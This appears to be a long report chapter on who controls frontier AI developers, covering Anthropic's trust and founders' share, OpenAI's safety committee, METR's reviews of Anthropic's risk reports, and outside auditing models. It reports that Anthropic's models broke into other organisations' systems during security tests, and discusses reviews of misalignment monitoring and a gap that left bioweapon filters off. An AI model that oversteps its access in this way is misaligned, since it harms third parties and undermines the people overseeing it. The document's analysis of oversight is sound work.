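KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's control of Anthropic's board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a founder and Dario Amodei's sister.

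An empty board seat also helps the founders. In early October, loops (2026) found, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty and that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. If the directors had split three to three over whether to launch a model, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, which had been empty since May.

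Most staff have no vote on a launch. They could still put pressure on the company by refusing to prepare the model or threatening to resign, and they might do this either to delay a launch or to push for one. July's open letter from employees suggests that many would support a delay, even though a delay could reduce the value of their shares.

Outside investors would have the least formal say. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no vote, and the public's Class A shares can't outvote the founders. However, several suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner and Beacon Bot stress that these contracts don't show that any supplier has used its rights to press Anthropic.

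Anthropic's bills would make it harder for anyone there to hold back a model. The company owes about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, nearly all for computing, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at its July to September rate. The share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so the company could afford to hold back a model for months. A board that wanted to hold one back indefinitely would have to plan for a much smaller company.

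Anthropic's founders could stop a launch that the trustees wanted more easily than the trustees could stop one that the founders wanted. The founders run the company day to day and could decline to release the model, while the trustees would have to win a board vote to overrule them. The structure is therefore better at letting the founders be careful than at making them careful. The sceptical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

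### Ending the trust, and Fried's case for a check by investors

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who worked on the trust's design, describes a check on the trustees that was meant to let a very large majority of shareholders remove the trust. The required majority grows over time, because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

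Some accounts have put the majority required for an override at 85 percent of votes. The charter that loops read in October contains no such rule, so it doesn't confirm the figure or show which shares would count towards it. It allows the trust's share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, so any override must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

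If the rule were 85 percent of ordinary votes, nobody could end the trust without the founders, who have about 61 percent, and the founders would need about three fifths of the remaining votes. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the support of employees, whose special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, the people most likely to be angry about a blocked launch could remove the trust that blocked it, although many of those employees might side with the trust.

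Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks investors need a check on whoever guards a company's mission. Fortune (2026) reports that in a paper that predates the founders' share, he prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because a large majority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. Trustees with no money at stake might be careless or wrong about what benefits humanity, and without that power investors could only sell their shares. Similar trouble arose at a smaller company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought it in 2000 and left an independent board to protect its social mission, but Unilever and the board later fought each other in court.

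Opponents worry that letting investors check the trust defeats its purpose, because the trust matters most when safety is very expensive, which is also when investors most want to remove the trust. Before the founders' share existed, one critic imagined an activist investor buying enough shares to reach the threshold, replacing Anthropic's managers with people who cared only about profit, and selling once the price had risen.

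Overruling the trustees would require more people to agree if each shareholder had votes equal to the square root of their holding. An investor with 10,000 shares would have 100 votes, while 100 employees with 100 shares each would have 1,000 votes between them. This might address Fried's concern about bad trustees, because small shareholders would also want to remove a trust that was ruining the company. But it wouldn't help if nearly all the shareholders preferred profit to caution.

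While the founders' share lasts, no outsider can buy a majority of votes, which solves the activist problem. The share also weakens the check that Fried liked. If the override counts ordinary votes, investors can no longer act against the founders' wishes, and on Mowshowitz's reading the override may not need investors at all. Fried told the Irish Times that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority but didn't "fundamentally change the governance of the company".

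### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no formal way to remove it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

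OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it lost because the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere. A later review commissioned by OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of its products. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a board can fail to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about whether a board could delay a launch, which staff might accept more readily.

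When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the two.

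The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety framework. Anthropic's trustees lack this kind of power. The committee can use it only if managers tell it about a problem in time. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 and left that September.

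Overlap between the foundation's board and the company's could also make the committee less independent. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company. The main exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who weren't on the company's board. Even so, if the committee wanted to stop a launch, it could be opposed by people who had approved sales plans that depended on that launch.

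The foundation also gains when OpenAI does. If the company were worth $1 trillion and halting a release cut that by 5 percent, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have given to charity, whereas Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing in a similar case. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns, so that decision doesn't show that the committee would overrule determined executives.

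Fried prefers Anthropic's design because OpenAI's investors can't end the foundation's control. Public officials enforce OpenAI's agreement. If the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he told Fortune. An attorney general who agreed would in effect be giving up some protection for the public in exchange for a higher value for the foundation's own shares.

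### Google DeepMind and Meta

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has a body charged with protecting its mission. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without one in 2021. Alphabet and Meta are conventional corporations whose directors answer to shareholders. The directors could still defend spending on safety, because American courts give them a lot of room to decide what will help a company in the long run.

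In practice, the founders of Meta and Alphabet are in charge. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Ordinary shareholders couldn't stop Zuckerberg from cancelling a dangerous model, however much money it would have made, and he could also launch one over the objections of his whole safety staff. Anthropic's founders have similar control over shareholder votes, but unlike Zuckerberg they can't choose most of the board.

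### Who hears the safety staff

A board can stop a dangerous launch only if it learns about the danger beforehand. In many companies, safety staff report to the person responsible for the product, who can soften a warning or leave it out. Reporting directly to the board fixes this, but managers still control the safety team's budget and the launch schedule. If the tests finish the day before the release, the board will hear the warning too late to do much.

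Boeing's experience shows the limits of changing the reporting line alone. After two of its 737 MAX planes crashed, the company announced in 2019 that its engineers would report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of its business units. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The new reporting line may have helped with design problems, but the missing bolts were a manufacturing error.

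The frontier developers have adopted parts of this design. KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose Narasimhan and apparently Liddell. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. But reporting to the board doesn't always protect staff. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October had, by their own account, coordinated with board members.

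### A veto over releases

A safety chief who can veto a launch doesn't have to persuade the chief executive, who has strong reasons to favour it. The safety chief's independence matters more than the formal power, because a company can replace one who says no too often. A company can also avoid the veto by calling a launch a "preview", or by using the model internally without releasing it.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who under its 2024 safety policy decided with the chief executive whether a model had adequate safeguards. That year the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who now also helps direct the founders' share. Kaplan can probably resist pressure from the sales staff better than an ordinary employee. But he owns more than 230 million shares, and in a dispute between the founders and the trust he would be both a party and one of the people making the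 safety decision.

### A guaranteed share of computing power

If safety researchers were entitled to, say, 15 percent of a company's chips, they wouldn't have to compete with product teams for them. But the company would then be tempted to count product work as safety work, or to provide the chips when nobody else wanted them. OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023 but published no schedule, and Anthropic hasn't promised a minimum.

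A minimum also has a drawback for safety itself. The right amount of safety research may change from month to month, and a team with a fixed allowance might use computing power on projects of little value to avoid losing it. A board could deal with this by letting the team save what it doesn't use for later.

### Pay that doesn't depend on sales

European banking rules require banks to set the pay of risk-control staff independently of the performance of the business units they oversee, so that a trader's profits don't raise the pay of the person checking the trades. An AI company could do the same with bonuses, but shares would still tie its safety staff's wealth to sales. A researcher with a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $5 million would lose $100,000, a quarter of their salary, if a delayed release cut the share price by 2 percent.

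A company could pay safety staff in cash instead of equity, or through a fund that holds shares in many companies. This would remove most of the conflict of interest but might drive away good researchers, who could earn far more by joining another team. Some people would worry that staff without shares had less influence over colleagues with shares. Anthropic's trustees own no stock, but its safety staff can, and no frontier developer has announced that it pays its whole safety team without using equity.

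### Internal audit

None of these designs includes a check on whether the safety team does its own job well. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need internal auditors for this. The idea comes from the "three lines of defence" model of risk management. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, and a separate risk team advises and challenges them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, independently of management.

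Suppose a company's safety framework requires a test for dangerous abilities before any internal use of a new model. Auditors might examine 20 models that staff had used internally and find that 3 never had the test. The safety team might not have known, or might have known and said nothing. Either way, the board would learn that the framework wasn't working, which it wouldn't have learned from a report on the other 17 models.

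Managers can weaken internal auditors by limiting what they may examine or by hiring accountants who don't understand AI. A board can also ignore their findings, and the auditors have some of the same worries about their jobs as other employees. Large listed companies commonly have internal auditors, who tend to concentrate on financial controls and legal compliance. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have them, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, doesn't. The leading developers have published little about whether their auditors examine safety tests, so it is difficult to tell whether any has adopted Schuett's proposal.

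### Whether protection from investors also protects the founders

Anthropic justifies its founders' control by their commitment to its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also warned investors that decisions made for the mission might reduce the value of their shares. The founders' control lets them delay a model without worrying that shareholders will vote them out.

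They are just as safe if they rush one. The founders' share protects them whatever their reason for ignoring shareholders, even if they stopped caring about safety. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, but this wouldn't reduce the group's control. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 percent of their shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

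Founders of companies with no safety mission often arrange the same thing. According to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So a wish to protect safety isn't needed to explain why Anthropic's founders wanted most of the votes, though this doesn't show that they are insincere.

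The trust already elected a majority of the board before the listing, so it could have protected the company from impatient shareholders. The founders' share mainly adds protection for the founders, who will elect the other three directors for years. But the share also protects the trust if ordinary votes count towards ending it, because outside investors could no longer end it alone. And if the trustees turned out to be poor judges of AI risk, the founders could resist them.

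Anthropic could have given the founders a narrower power. Employees' Class E shares already carry votes on only a few special matters, and a founders' share could have covered only the sale of the company, changes to its public purpose and the end of the trust. Ordinary shareholders would then have elected three directors, giving investors influence on the board but no majority. Anthropic might reasonably have feared, though, that those three would need to persuade only one of the trust's directors to put profit first.

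The founders' share will eventually lapse. The process starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, and according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, the company takes the share back 450 days later. That is about 18 months in total, although the Los Angeles Times put it at about three years. The trust would keep its right to elect directors, and the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover slower. Until the share lapses, four people can outvote every other shareholder, and the trustees who might restrain them choose their own successors.

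## Outside auditors and regulators, and who pays them

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee get much of their information from the managers they are supposed to check. An outside inspector could look at the evidence directly. But in many industries the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector, and researchers have measured how this affects the inspection results.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

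Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Yet factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

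Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years in a sample of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the factories at random for the new rules and randomly assigned an auditor to each of these. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so a factory couldn't reward a favorable report or punish an unfavorable one. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

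They also repeated some readings at factories still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit for airborne dust, with 73 percent of all factories only just within it. The repeat readings showed that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

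Under the new rules, false readings of this kind fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of the total. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied. The reform therefore worked by changing auditors' incentives, not by bringing in more honest firms.

The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the range to about 42nd out of 100, counting from the cleanest. The dirtiest factories improved most. They had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations and had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial.

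The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. A factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings do little if lenient auditors keep getting most of the work. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors reporting 39 percent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

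### Drug trials

Medicine offers larger-scale evidence, though it comes from comparisons rather than an experiment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked (uncertainty range 19 to 37 percent). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

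The sponsored drug studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias probably comes from elsewhere, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Companies may also choose to test the drugs most likely to succeed, which would explain part of the gap without bias. The sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their results. An AI safety test can likewise be accurate in every detail and still mislead if the company paying for it decides what to test and how to summarise the results.

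### What carries over to AI

The main lesson of the Gujarat trial is that paid inspectors of any kind are more honest when the company they inspect can't choose, pay or drop them, and when someone else repeats part of their work. A regulator could copy this for AI by charging developers a fee, using it to pay evaluators the regulator assigns, and having a second team rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the model.

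The second team would be hard to find. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat trial, but few organisations can test a frontier model well. If there were four evaluators and five developers, random assignment would soon send the same evaluators back to the same companies, and a ban on repeat work would eventually leave no evaluator eligible. Anybody could sample a factory's chimney without learning its trade secrets, but testing an unreleased model or inspecting how a company trains it means seeing material that rivals and criminals would like to have, so each extra checker adds to the risk of a leak.

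AI also has no equivalent of Gujarat's legal dust limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's advice that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can depend on whether a test uses multiple-choice or open questions, and even on the order of the options. An evaluator can therefore be lenient without falsifying anything, and a different result from a second team wouldn't show that the first was dishonest.

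AI companies also set their own limits, unlike Gujarat's factories, which could corrupt the measurements but not change the limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might give relevant attackers significant help but didn't meet the new threshold.

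### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The fullest record of outside checking at a frontier developer comes from METR, which reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026. Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR took no fee because it is funded by donations. However, AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free.

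The first review concerned a claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating scientific research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

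METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent, so the survey would have recorded unanimous reassurance even if all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent. Staff could see from the form's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level. Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic asked those five what they had meant. The company then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

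Anthropic showed METR more than it showed the public, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report didn't show this. METR based its conclusion on its own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

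That reasoning was sound in May, when METR published, but it relied on outside evidence that wasn't available before the model went on sale. A reviewer asked to approve the launch would have had only the company's evidence, which METR thought inadequate. METR says it would probably have asked for much more information without the outside evidence.

A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information from METR's review and to veto its publication, but Anthropic did neither. METR sent the company a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then published two versions, one on the report as it stood and one allowing for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The main correction was to the sentence about the survey. METR recommended that the survey use neutral wording, include more participants and offer an answer such as "less than 1 percent".

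The second review, in October, covered the risk that a model pursuing the wrong goals would do serious harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had a veto and again redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

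For the third review, Anthropic let METR examine internal data over about 11 weeks and interview staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. As the earlier discussion of Anthropic's safety policy explained, a company that judges its own models has a financial reason to decide that they fall below such thresholds. METR, an outsider with good access, was less sure than Anthropic that these models did.

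This time Anthropic withheld a lot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, quotes METR saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Readers can't see the redacted passages, so they can't tell which were withheld to protect Anthropic and which to protect the public.

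The terms had improved in one respect. In May, METR said it wanted companies to give up their general veto and keep only the right to redact. In November, it said Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted text and whether important findings depended on it. Readers of the third review therefore know that they are missing something important. METR still had no power to declare that a threshold had been crossed or to make Anthropic respond.

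### The rating Anthropic corrected itself

Anthropic's August report also changed a rating in the February report from "very low" to "low" because of a gap in the company's safeguards that had been open for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the rating covered known chemical and biological weapons, not new ones.

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models to produce training feedback. About 50,000 people had access and held some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the record-keeping, so nothing alerted the staff who review suspicious conversations. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a model, which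 flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or from people paid to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

The company publicly corrected its own rating, which gave critics an easy target and is some evidence of candour. But the episode also shows how little can be concluded about a whole report from a review of one section. METR said in its review of the February report that it had not covered the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, a reviewer reading the report could hardly have found the gap, because the report didn't consider the contractors' platforms at all. Finding it required searching the company's systems.

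Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer did help uncover another failure. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff, while collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth case in it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

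Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 compare the draft August report with internal documents. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that the company published the criticism. A model's review is quick and cheap, but Anthropic trains the model and decides what to do with the result. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the reports, but hadn't done so by mid-August.

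### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay promised embedded evaluators, a closer kind of check. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these outsiders will have access comparable to an employee's. They are to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk to staff, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom some financial regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state and the bank can't dismiss them.

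Anthropic's first choice for in-house safety evaluation was Accenture, a consulting firm. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on the work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come "from pooled or government sources", much as in Gujarat. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reported that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was also working as an evaluator. Altman has said OpenAI will offer outsiders similar access, and the leading developers signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

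On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, at a minimum, an independent evaluator shouldn't belong to or answer to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, since it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could lose far more from a quarrel with Anthropic than its evaluation fees.

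METR meets the letter's financial conditions more easily, but its critics point to other ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its building also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

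METR's record weakens the first objection. METR has contradicted Anthropic in print about Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and threshold, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. The objection about authority is harder to answer. The three conditions reported from the letter don't stop a developer from replacing an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

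### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review, as by METR | The developer | Donors, with free model use from the developer | The developer, by withdrawing access |
| Embedded evaluators, as by Accenture | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer can switch; the government can cancel a licence |
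| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The government |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | The developer can change insurers but must keep cover |
| Joint safety research | The companies together | The companies together | Any company, by leaving |

Voluntary review, embedded evaluators and joint research can all start without a new law. A developer can also try out ways of sharing secrets with outsiders and later ask legislators to require what worked. Comparing several companies in one assessment gives the reviewer some protection that it lacks when it works for one company at a time, because a company that withdrew from the next assessment would be conspicuous. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which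 assessed the AI agents they use internally.

Licensed private verifiers are a compromise between voluntary review and state inspection. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version in 2019. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and license private verifiers to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. Verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay higher salaries than a government agency.

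Gujarat's old system was close to this. The state certified the auditors and each factory hired one, which created a market in favourable reports. Credit ratings show the same danger. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake. Licensed verifiers would be more trustworthy if the government assigned them, paid them from a common fund and tested their work, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to make them better.

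Government evaluators don't need a developer's goodwill to stay in business, and some already test frontier models. Anthropic's account of its four incidents mentions another, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. But officials can also intervene without clear rules. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that the government planned to approve the model's early customers one by one. The delay lasted a couple of weeks. Hashim thought it good that the government was acting at all, but it had no published standard for what made a model safe to release. *AI #176 Part 2*, on the blog thezvi, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, as saying President Trump would never set up a formal licensing system. Without one, a company that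 is refused has no rule to appeal to, and the public can't tell whether the decision was about safety or politics.

### The bills in Congress and the European rules

Three proposals in Congress would give American evaluators a legal basis. Transformer described them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December.

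The two bills differ in how much they leave to the regulator and the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have less idea in advance of what would pass. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The company couldn't earn anything from the model until the regulator agreed, so it would have a reason to supply evidence quickly.

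The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to bank supervision. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators, but under the Act it would not choose them. The Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, like the Hugging Face break-in, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, as METR estimated, those 18 months would bring as much progress on well-specified tasks as three years used to.

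A pre-release approval rule would also miss accidents like the July break-in, which the other two ideas might catch. The break-in happened during a company's own tests, and under this rule an evaluator would first see a model when the company applies to release it.

The European Union relies more on the companies' own assessments, which regulators can check. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict a model's sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers are also expected to bring in independent evaluators for most new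 models of this kind, but they can choose the evaluators.

Europe lets AI developers keep their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, but gives the regulator the right to repeat the auditors' tests. How well that works depends on how often the regulator repeats them. Auditors in the Gujarat trial knew that one in five of their readings would be repeated, but the European Commission has not announced a rate for its own checks.

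### Insurance and research between rivals

Compulsory insurance would give a private company a financial interest in finding danger. An insurer that approves a reckless developer has to pay for the accidents, whereas Gujarat's auditors lost nothing when a factory polluted. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident costing $500 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will charge at least that much. If a safeguard halves the chance, the premium can fall by $5 million a year, so the developer will install it if it costs less than that. This only works if the developer is liable, because an insurer has no reason to care about harm that the developer doesn't have to pay for. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would therefore complement compulsory insurance.

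Insurance does much less to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and the law requires its developer to carry $1 billion of insurance. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million a year, so it will spend little on inspecting the developer. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for an event that hasn't happened. A developer might even become less careful if its premium didn't depend on how it behaved.

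Competitors can also check one another. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, which included weaknesses in both companies' models. A rival has expertise that many outside evaluators lack and a strong incentive to look for faults, though it also has a reason to exaggerate them.

Research that companies share faces a different problem, because each hopes that another will pay. Suppose a new testing method costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. None will build it alone, but if they split the cost, each spends $2 million and gets something worth $4 million. In a paper on cooperation between developers, Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law may put companies off such projects and proposes clearer legal protection for them.

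That protection would need limits. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros, but did not fine Daimler because it had reported the cartel. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a test that all could easily pass. Sharing methods and results is less risky than agreeing on how much safety is enough, and having a regulator attend the meetings could help prevent such agreements.

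### How outside checks fail

An evaluator that depends on a company for access can become cautious even if nobody bribes it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing access to one would remove much of what the evaluator studies, along with data it can't get elsewhere. To avoid that, it might soften its wording or spend its time on questions the company is happy to discuss. Evaluators also rely on employees for information, and OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak may have made some of its employees more guarded with METR. A legal right of access would remove most of the evaluator's dependence on the company, but employees would still need protection when they answered its questions.

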